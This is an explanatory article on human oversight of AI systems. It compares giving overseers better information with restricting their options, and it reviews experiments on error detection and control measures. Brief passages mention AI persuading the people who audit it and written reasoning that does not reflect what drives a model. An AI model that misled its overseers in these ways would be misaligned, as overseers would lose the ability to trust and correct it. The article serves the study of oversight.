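# Informing or Restricting the Human Overseer of an AI System

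## Human oversight and the two ways of making it safer

In human oversight of an AI system, a person called the overseer monitors the system while it runs and intervenes when it is about to cause harm. Governments and companies rely on oversight where AI takes part in decisions with serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis or driving, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Overseers can make mistakes too. The two main ways to reduce these mistakes are to help the overseer understand the situation better and to remove dangerous choices from the overseer's options.

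In an online experiment from *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a person watches the video feed of a delivery drone that flies itself. The screen also shows the altitude, the battery level, the wind speed, the distance to the next obstacle and whether the propeller and camera still work. When the drone heads for trees, an alarm sounds and some of the icons on the screen light up. Ten seconds later, the video disappears and six actions appear: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, or land at a particular location. The person has seven seconds to pick one.

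A designer who wants fewer crashes can give the overseer more information. The screen could name the cause of the alarm, mark the landing sites that the battery can still reach, and show where each manoeuvre would take the drone. The overseer could still steer into the trees, however. Another designer might have an AI model judge the six actions, then grey out and disable the buttons for those it rates unsafe. This would stop the overseer from steering into the trees, but if the model misjudged the scene, the overseer might see the right action and be unable to choose it.

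The extra information is a case of cognitive support, which covers any measure meant to improve what the overseer knows or notices while leaving every option open, such as displays, alerts, explanations and training. The greyed-out buttons are a case of restriction, which covers any measure that makes an option unavailable to the overseer, or available only under a condition the overseer cannot meet alone, such as a second person's consent. Restriction shortens the menu, meaning the set of actions the overseer can select. Because it limits the human, it differs from limiting in advance what an AI agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats limiting the agent in this way as a form of oversight in its own right.

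### Who counts as an overseer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it, so a passer-by who happens to notice a fault is not an overseer.

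On this account, monitoring means picking up signals. The relevant signal has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A wind speed reading is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know how much wind the drone can withstand. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority and skill to act, and there has to be a workable action at that moment.

The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues add in the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, that training, interface design and organisational conditions are not themselves oversight, though oversight depends on them. The same is true of cognitive support and restriction. Designers and employers put these in place, mostly before any emergency starts, and the overseer then has to work with the result.

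Oversight can also be slower than in the drone case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a radiologist who corrects one AI-written report, a developer who watches for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer who can demand that the developer retrain the model. The choice between informing and restricting is hardest in real-time work, because the drone's overseer has to use whatever is on the screen, while a developer with a week can look up missing information or ask a colleague.

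People often use "oversight" for any arrangement that involves a human. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think this conflates two different roles, which they distinguish by what happens if the human does nothing. The human's role is constitutive, like a gate, when no output takes effect until the human acts. It is corrective, like a switch, when the system carries on by default and the human can stop it or change what it does. A well-known scale of automation levels treats this difference as just one more step. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead.

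Baum and Laux treat oversight as corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A clerk who must click "approve" before any output is released is not an overseer just because of that role. An overseer who watches closely all day and never intervenes may still be doing the job well, because they would have intervened if an output had been defective.

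The same person can hold both jobs. For example, the driver of an autonomous car may have to enter the destination, which makes the driver a gate for navigation, and also stand ready to take over if the driving goes wrong. Baum and Laux accept this but warn that someone busy running a process may lack the distance needed to judge it.

They also concede that the classification depends on where one draws the edges of the process. In the drone example, the person watching is a switch over the whole flight, since the drone flies without them. But once the drone has handed over control, it makes no manoeuvre until the person picks one, so for those seven seconds they look much like a gate. This ambiguity hardly matters with six live buttons, because the person still has to judge the situation. With one live button, the person either approves the AI's choice or lets the drone crash, and it is hard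 to say how this job differs from the clerk's.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Giving someone the title of overseer does not make them any good at it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of the job, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

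- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer whose stop button is broken lacks it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about what is happening, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Someone who hears the drone's alarm but cannot tell whether the wind or the battery set it off lacks it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide for any of the courses of action open to them and carry it through. This fails when watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
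- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due. A racist who oversees a university admissions system, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, does not.

Some of these conditions are less demanding than they sound. Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose. Self-control does not require deliberation, so a factory overseer who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a worker, still has it. Causal power is stricter in one respect, because it excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which appear to give the overseer influence but cannot make a relevant difference. An option can still be real if using it would be foolish, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

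The conditions can also fail together. A few seconds' warning may leave too little time to understand the situation, and if the chance to override an output lasts only a split second, the overseer may not press the button in time. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues don't specify that threshold, which is reasonable for a general theory but gives little guidance to someone designing a particular drone.

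Sterz and colleagues summarize the scheme as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." Most philosophical accounts make responsibility for an outcome depend on a causal connection to it, sufficient knowledge and some autonomy, and the first three conditions supply these. An overseer who meets all three is morally responsible for reducing the risk, whether or not they care to. The racist in the admissions office is fully responsible but still ineffective. The formula concerns only moral responsibility, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading it as a legal test. It also allows several people to be responsible at once, so hiring an overseer does not relieve the company that deploys the system of responsibility.

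Later work has widely taken up the four conditions. The Dagstuhl report adopts them, and Gaube and colleagues tie monitoring to epistemic access and intervention to causal power. But Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also contributed to both later works, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Researchers also disagree about what makes oversight effective. Gaube and colleagues assess it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, while Sterz and colleagues look at what the overseer can do, knows and wants. The two should usually go together, but they don't when the overseer has only one working button and it is always the right one. Crashes become rare, so the arrangement does well by the measure of harm, yet the overseer contributes almost nothing and may understand even less. Greying out the other five buttons would therefore be acceptable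 to an operator who cares only about crashes, but not to one who wants a responsible human in charge.

### Where the two measures act

Cognitive support mainly improves epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list explanations of the system's outputs and clearer presentation of its data among the design features that improve such access. An alert that regains a distracted overseer's attention also helps with self-control, and training can in principle help with all four conditions. Fitting intentions are the hardest condition for a designer to influence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, acknowledge that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions from overseeing badly, though they expect motivating and satisfying work to make good intentions more likely.

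Restriction limits the overseer's causal power. It doesn't improve the overseer's knowledge or attention, but it can make ignorance and inattention less harmful. If "fly left" is greyed out when there are trees to the left, an overseer who doesn't know about the trees, or who has been daydreaming and presses the button in a panic, won't send the drone into them. The disabled button would also stop a saboteur from doing so deliberately.

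Greying out a button prevents a wrong action but doesn't help when the overseer fails to act. If the drone needs a manoeuvre and the overseer has fallen asleep, it will crash however many buttons are greyed out. An alarm helps more than any restriction in that case, unless the designer lets the machine act by itself, which leaves the overseer with little to do.

How much causal power the overseer loses depends on which options are removed. If there are trees to the left, removing "fly left" prevents one way of crashing, and the overseer can still save the drone. But if flying higher is the only way over the trees, removing "fly higher" takes away the overseer's power to save it. The remaining buttons are then pseudo-options, because the drone crashes whichever one the overseer presses. Restriction therefore depends on the judgement of whoever or whatever decides which actions are unsafe,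 while cognitive support depends on the overseer's ability to use the information in time.

Some designs are hard to classify as informing or restricting the overseer without knowing the details. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of autonomous vehicles and takes over when a vehicle reports a critical situation. According to Langer and colleagues, the group wanted the overseer to receive the vehicle's location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action, perhaps as a list of pre-selected options. Such a list is information if the overseer can still take an action that is not on it, and a restriction if they cannot.

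### The question and the dilemma

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) accept that extra information and recommendations can improve epistemic access, but write that in high-stakes work "improving cognitive factors might not be enough". A bored or distracted overseer will struggle to keep track of the situation, and there may then be strong reasons to restrict the overseer's choices as well as provide information. However, restriction weakens the causal connection between what the overseer does and whether the drone crashes, and so diminishes the overseer's moral responsibility. In extreme cases, it leaves the overseer as a scapegoat. The dilemma for Faas and colleagues is that restricting the overseer can improve safety but may undermine genuine moral responsibility, which they take to be the reason for employing a human overseer.

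## Giving the overseer better information and understanding

Epistemic access has several parts, and an overseer can have some without the others. In the drone example, the overseer has to know the state of the system, such as the wind speed and battery level, the risk posed by the trees, and where each of the six manoeuvres would take the drone. Sterz and colleagues also include a part that concerns values, knowing which of the possible effects are most desirable. If the drone can come down only on a parked car or in a garden full of children, an overseer who understands all the physics still has to know that the car matters less than the children.

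The relevant norms are not always so obvious. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. The system's builder measures fairness by a minimum selection rate for minority groups. The employer using the system has an overseer, whose job under the AI Act includes protecting fundamental rights. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the builder's idea of fairness binds that overseer, and the Act leaves this unclear. Until somebody settles the standard, an overseer could know everything about a shortlist and still be unable to say whether it is unfair, so a better display would not solve the problem.

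### Information, trust and the feeling of understanding

An overseer can see more text on a screen and still know no more than before. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes constructed tasks that illustrate this. In one, an AI assistant recommends a French restaurant in Nashville to someone who wants good food and service on a budget. The person checking the recommendation sees four restaurants and seven customer reviews, one of which complains about an $80 meal. If the reviews don't name the restaurants, the checker can't tell which one the complaint is about. Adding a seven-step account of how carefully the assistant checked the budget wouldn't solve this problem, but labeling the review with the restaurant's name would.

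Trusting a system is also different from knowing when it is wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, imagines a hospital AI called DocBot that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while the doctors who oversee it would be right in only 80%. A doctor who trusts DocBot completely and approves everything will be right 90% of the time but catch none of its errors, while one who distrusts it completely and always substitutes their own diagnosis will correct some errors but introduce more. A third doctor, who has exactly the right amount of trust and believes that one diagnosis in ten is wrong, still doesn't know which one it is.

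People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and humans argued for policy positions in text conversations, and the people they talked to then reported how much they had learned. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally strongly associated with a sense of having learned a lot. People's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). So overseers' reports that an explanation was clear and helpful are weak evidence that it improved their epistemic access. A better test is to give them outputs that contain errors and see whether they object.

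### The main kinds of cognitive support

The most familiar kind are status displays, which show the state of the system, and alerts, which prompt the overseer to check it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an automated warning when a key measure goes out of bounds. Someone must decide in advance what to measure, so both help less with failures nobody anticipated. People also learn to dismiss alerts that are usually false, as doctors do with many medication warnings.

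Explanations give the AI's reasons for an output. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the hope that a person who sees these reasons will notice when the AI is about to decide on discriminatory grounds, and will follow its thinking better when it is right. An overseer learns little from a job applicant's score of 4 out of 10, but can object if the explanation mentions the applicant's age. This only works if the explanation contains the real reason, or at least something the overseer can check.

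Knowing how uncertain an AI says it is helps the overseer decide what to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. An overseer with little time could then focus on the sentences with low confidence. The method fails if the AI is just as confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that on three sets of questions about detecting deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

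In training with known errors, a trainer plants faults in a batch of outputs, and the overseer tries to find them. Afterwards the overseer learns which faults they missed and which sound outputs they rejected. This teaches them what failures look like and lets the employer measure how well they do the job. The weakness is that the trainer can only plant faults they can think of. Sterz and colleagues also note that the evidence that training helps is inconsistent.

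Some measures make people decide before they see the AI's answer. The idea is that a person who has already committed to a view will notice a disagreement, while a person who sees the AI's answer first may never form a view. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced excessive reliance on AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and analyses a procedure in which the human and the AI judge each case separately, and a second human breaks the tie if they disagree. If the humans are right with probability p and the AI with probability q, there are two possible answers, and everybody's errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

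pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp.

The first term covers cases in which the first human and the AI are both right. The second covers cases in which only the first human is right and the second human sides with them, and the third covers cases in which only the AI is right and the second human sides with it. With the DocBot figures, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the terms add up to 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or about 93%. That is more accurate than DocBot alone, even though both doctors are less accurate than DocBot. Real doctors tend to find the same cases hard, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. The procedure also doesn't improve either doctor's understanding, and it is partly a restriction because the first doctor can no longer settle the case alone.

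Finally, a second AI model can criticise the output of the first. Checking a specific objection to a long answer may be much easier for the human than finding a flaw in it. In a variant called debate, two AI models (or two copies of one) argue for opposite conclusions and the human judges between them. As Xu and colleagues point out, an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. If so, it will miss the same errors, and the human may take the lack of objections as a sign that the answer is correct.

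### Measuring error detection

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of oversight, since a doctor who approves everything DocBot produces scores 90%. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. Here, the signal is an error in the AI's output. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags.

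The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but impressions vary, so some sound outputs look worse than some faulty ones. The overseer flags everything that looks worse than a certain threshold. In the standard version, where both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, two numbers describe the overseer:

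d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the overseer can tell sound outputs from faulty ones. It is the distance between the average sound output and the average faulty one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the overseer needs a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and a negative c means they flag readily.

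Suppose an overseer catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs. Then d' is 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81. If a better display raises the hit rate to 85% without changing the false alarm rate, d' rises to about 2.32, though the overseer still misses 15% of errors. An overseer could also reach 85% just by becoming more suspicious, with d' unchanged, but would then wrongly flag about 22% of sound outputs.

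| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Better informed | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| More suspicious | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.81 | −0.13 |

An employer who counts only the errors caught can't tell the better-informed overseer from the more suspicious one. This matters a great deal when errors are rare. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 errors, both overseers catch eight or nine, but the better-informed one raises 99 false alarms and the more suspicious one raises about 219.

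How suspicious should an overseer be? As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the costs of the possible mistakes. If correct decisions cost nothing and p is now the share of outputs that are faulty, the overseer should flag an output when the impression it gives is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

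β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error).

An attentive, perfectly rational overseer can still miss a large share of errors. Suppose that one output in a hundred is faulty and that missing an error is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. Then β is 9.9, and the first overseer in the table, with a d' of 1.81, catches only about 36% of errors at the best threshold. With the better display, the overseer catches about 57%. Flagging more outputs would do more harm through false alarms than it would prevent by catching errors. If a missed error means a death, missing one is much worse relative to a false alarm, and the overseer should flag far more outputs, provided that somebody can deal with all the false alarms.

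According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person with an alarm should use a lower threshold for deciding that something is wrong when the alarm has sounded than when it hasn't. This is sensible on average, but it makes the person more likely to miss errors that the alarm missed. The type of help can also shift the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. Recommendations can shift people's thresholds without any visible change in performance, while help with weighing hypotheses leaves thresholds about where they would be without AI.

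Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the same scheme to unfair outputs, but doing so requires first choosing a standard of fairness. In the interview example, flagging a shortlist might count as a hit by the employer's standard and as a false alarm by the builder's.

### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known review of human-AI combinations, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations did best in tasks where humans outperformed the AI, and in creating content.

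This result is discouraging for oversight, but the comparison is demanding. If the AI is already better than the human, the human improves on it only by correcting more errors than they introduce. The comparison helps in deciding whether to add a human to a good AI system, but much less in choosing a display that would help a human who has to be there anyway. The experiments also used AI systems that are now at least three years old.

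Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI fact-checker's output to show human raters. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual human raters recruited online. The researchers then concentrated on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, because humans were more accurate than the AI on those. Ten groups of raters worked with different parts of the AI's output or with no help.

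Only the version that showed raters the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly helped. Those raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, raters with quotations did about as well as those without help (64.0% and 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

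A combined procedure, which accepted the AI's confident verdicts and passed the other sentences to several raters who saw the quotations, reached 91.3% on the full set, more than the AI or the humans managed alone. This is good evidence that support can work, but the benefit to the raters did not last. In a later round, when the pool of raters had gained practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output with confidence scores now made raters less accurate overall. Someone who oversees an AI system for a living probably resembles the practised raters more than the beginners.

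*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) recounts a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI that gave explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), by contrast, explanations extracted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict. People who read them relied on wrong advice no more than people who got no explanation. One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check a quotation against the claim but have to trust a model's account of its own reasoning. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

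Xu and colleagues tried AI help on a wider range of tasks. They gave 1,886 questions about general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception to members of the public and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the humans' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers could have improved only modestly on the AI.

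The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions on which it was least confident. On 122 of these questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. That may be too harsh, since people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong, and a sample of this size could easily miss a small gain. But the help did little to improve people's ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which is the overseer's job.

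Another form of help split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts that the AI was unsure about. This method showed no such gap between the AI's right and wrong answers, and it raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts. It did not help people detect deception. The AI had divided the conversations by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice, and none of the questions were about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

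There is less direct evidence on critique by a second AI. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier results as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find flaws in AI-written code, outperformed individual humans, but humans working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate has helped only when the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. In Jain and colleagues' own experiment, one group of raters saw the AI argue both that a sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. Those raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than raters without help and may have ignored both arguments.

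Chen and colleagues used five AI models as overseers instead of humans. The models judged recommendations like the one for the Nashville restaurant, some with a planted error. They caught at least 99% of the errors, even when the recommendation came with a false claim that the incorrect point had been checked. But longer accounts of careful checking made some models reject sound recommendations more often. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. In signal-detection terms, the criterion for rejecting a recommendation shifted, while the errors remained as easy to detect. Two Anthropic models barely changed, and naming the restaurant in each review reduced the problem for the others.

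These results are encouraging for errors that are visible in the text. The review that exposed the error was always available, so the experiment can't show how the models would handle a concealed error. A critic that objects to 96% of sound work also gives a human overseer little help in deciding which outputs to examine.

### Why better information can fall short

Information that helps an overseer judge individual outputs doesn't help with the outputs they have no time to check. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If an overseer has time for a random half of the outputs and catches 70% of the errors in that half, they catch 35% of all errors. Raising the 70%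 to 85% brings the total to only 42.5%. Participants preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases, which makes better use of the time if the errors are in those places.

In real-time work, the overseer may also lack the time to use the information on the screen. The drone's overseer has seven seconds, which is enough to recognise a familiar problem but not to read a paragraph about an unfamiliar one. Boredom makes this worse. If the overseer's mind has wandered, an alarm may bring back their attention, but they then have to use some of the seven seconds to work out what has been happening.

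Over-reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when the person would have done better alone, is harder to get rid of because it is often reasonable. Checking takes effort, and when the AI is usually right, that effort is usually wasted. *Beyond AI advice* finds that people advised by an AI more accurate than themselves generally do better if they lean towards accepting its advice. But this habit also lets through the AI's occasional errors. Xu and colleagues saw people use the AI's suggestions as a shortcut on tedious tasks, and fixate on its first suggestion even when the second was correct. People who have to approve an AI agent's actions all day face similar pressure.

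In-Mind notes that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced. Errors also become rarer, so the overseer gets less practice at finding them and has less reason to look for them.

The most troubling weakness is that the overseer's information often comes from the system they are overseeing. If the drone's altimeter fails, the altitude on the screen will be wrong, and an alarm that depends on it may never sound. A language model even writes the account of its own work, and Chen and colleagues point out that this account need not match what the model did. Reading a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is useful only while that reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, which it may do less as models change.

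An AI system may also be very good at convincing people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

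The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had since received coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. These findings complicate the case for helping overseers by giving them more explanation.

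Persuading the public about policy differs from persuading a trained overseer who can consult records, and these AI models had instructions to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could sway the people who audit it, but they did not test this. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect oversight, because an overseer usually decides within minutes of reading an AI's explanation.

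A partial remedy is to give the overseer information from sources the AI did not write. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' experiment came word for word from web pages, which may be part of why they misled people less than the AI's reasoning did. But the AI still selected them, and *Show me the evidence* warns that cherry-picked or out-of-context evidence could be highly persuasive.

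## Taking options away from the overseer

Let A be the set of all actions the overseer could take without any restriction, such as the drone's six manoeuvres, and let x be the situation. The menu, C(x), is the set of actions in A that the overseer can choose in that situation. With full choice, C(x) = A in every situation. A restriction removes at least one action from C(x) in at least one situation, so it may apply only in emergencies.

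*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind for a computer game about fighting a wildfire. At each step the player picks a burning tile to deal with, and the tiles the player cannot select appear faded. A number between 0 and 1, ε, sets how far an action may fall below an AI's top-rated action and still be selectable. At ε = 1 the player can choose anything. At ε = 0, apart from a small random element, only the top-rated action is left. Full choice and a single permitted action are therefore two ends of one scale, and a drone with four or two live buttons lies between them.

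### Levels and stages of automation

The well-known scale of automation levels also runs from human choice to machine choice. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. The version that most people quote comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reprints it in a paper on aviation. It has ten levels:

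- At level 1 the computer offers no help.
- At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it "narrows the selection down to a few", and at level 4 it suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto.
- From level 7 the computer acts without asking. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

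The levels rank how much the computer does, which is a poor guide to how much the human can still do. Restriction seems to belong at levels 3 and 4, but the wording of those levels also covers advice. An AI model that disables four of the drone's six buttons narrows the selection to two, and so does a model that highlights two buttons but leaves all six working, which is only advice. Level 6 also contains a restriction, because the human has only a few seconds to veto. Even at level 1, a padlock on a switch removes an option without any computer.

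Parasuraman and colleagues also divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Cognitive support mostly acts on the first two, although a recommendation acts on the third. Greying out a button also acts on the third. A designer could put the limit at the fourth by leaving all six buttons live and having the drone ignore "fly left" whenever it detects trees there. This gives the same protection against the trees, but the overseer loses some of the seven seconds by discovering the limit only after pressing the button. If a limit is needed, it's better to show it beforehand.

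### Four questions to ask about a limit

Some of the clearest examples of limits come from hospital software. The doctors who use it are ordering tests, not overseeing an AI system, but the limits work the same way. Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020), in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, reviewed 27 studies of such software and sorted the designs using an existing list of 53 tools in six categories. Three of the studies had taken an order option away, which none of the categories covered, so the reviewers added a seventh category called "restriction of choice".

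The table sorts limits by four questions. The drone examples in it are invented, apart from the greyed-out manoeuvres.

| Question | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit hard or soft? | Hard | The software blocks a laboratory test and directs the doctor to call the laboratory director |
| | Soft | An alert interrupts the doctor, who can order the test after clicking a response |
| When does someone set it? | In advance | A hospital deletes a test from the ordering system |
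| | Case by case | An AI model judges each scene and greys out the manoeuvres it rates unsafe |
| Who or what sets it? | The law | A regulator caps the altitude of delivery drones |
| | The employer | A delivery company blocks landings in schoolyards |
| | An AI model | A model selects the burning tiles that a player may pick |
| | The overseer | Before a flight over a motorway, the overseer locks "land immediately" |
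| Can anyone release it? | Nobody, during the flight | The maker builds the altitude cap into the drone |
| | Another person | A second overseer has to sign before the drone lands in a crowd |

Strictly speaking, only a hard limit is a restriction. A soft limit leaves the option available, because the overseer can override it alone after reading a warning or giving a reason. Lewkowicz and colleagues make the same distinction. They list the alert that needs a click under alerts and the block that sends doctors to the laboratory director under restriction of choice, although people call both "hard stops".

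A limit fixed in advance can still leave different options available in different cases. Some hospitals, for example, have order-frequency rules, which prevent a doctor from ordering the same test twice within a certain period. The doctor can order the test for a patient who hasn't had it recently, but not for one who had it this morning. The hospital can check such a rule against old cases before using it, and doctors can learn what it will do. When an AI model decides which options to allow by judging each situation, neither the employer nor the overseer may know which ones will be available until there is an emergency.

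Because a second signature is required, the two overseers together can choose to land the drone in the crowd, but neither can do so alone. Any account of the available options therefore has to specify whose options they are. Requiring two signatures is reasonable when the second overseer can answer in time and judges the case independently. If the drone has seven seconds left and the second overseer is away, the first is as restricted as if nobody could lift the limit. If the second overseer signs everything, the limit does not restrict the first in practice.

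### Limiting the AI and limiting the overseer

Engineers also take options away from AI systems, and people often confuse this with restricting the overseer. The mathematics is much the same. In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system through rewards, action masking filters out invalid or unsafe actions before the algorithm picks one, so it also replaces A with a smaller set. Straitouri and colleagues nevertheless call masks fundamentally different from their menus, because masks help an algorithm earn more reward while the menus help a human do so.

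The overseer can also limit the AI in advance. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) call this anticipatory oversight in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. An overseer who does this uses their options without losing any.

One can tell the two kinds of limit apart by listing what the overseer could do or permit before the limit and checking whether the limit removed any of those options. This test gives different results for three common safety measures.

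A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits an AI agent, for example by blocking its access to the internet. The overseer can still watch the agent, stop it and throw away its work. The sandbox takes no options away from an overseer who can grant the agent's request for access to an outside website. But if the company has built the sandbox so that nobody on duty can open it, it limits the overseer too, because they can no longer grant that access.

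A stop button that the AI cannot disable also limits the AI, and it helps the overseer because they can still stop the AI whatever it does. If the overseer can't disable the button either, they have technically lost an option, though one they would rarely want.

A company rule that prevents staff from switching approval off restricts the overseer. The agent has the same tools as before, but the overseer can no longer let it run all afternoon without asking for approval and has to answer each request. They can still approve everything without reading it. As with the clerk whom Baum and Laux don't count as an overseer, the rule guarantees that a human is in the process but not that anyone is overseeing it.

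A sandbox that stops an agent from deleting customer records may be an excellent idea, but its success is very weak evidence about whether to disable buttons on the overseer's screen. The sandbox helps even if the overseer is wise and attentive, and it takes no judgement away from them. Disabling a button helps only when the overseer would have pressed it wrongly, and it does damage when they would have pressed it rightly.

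### Advice, defaults, delays and full automation

Several other measures change what overseers do without removing any of their options. The most familiar is a recommendation, which the overseer can ignore. The greyed-out buttons in *Give Me a Choice*, by Faas and colleagues, were restrictions, even though the paper describes them as actions that the AI does not recommend. A participant who disagreed with the AI still couldn't press them.

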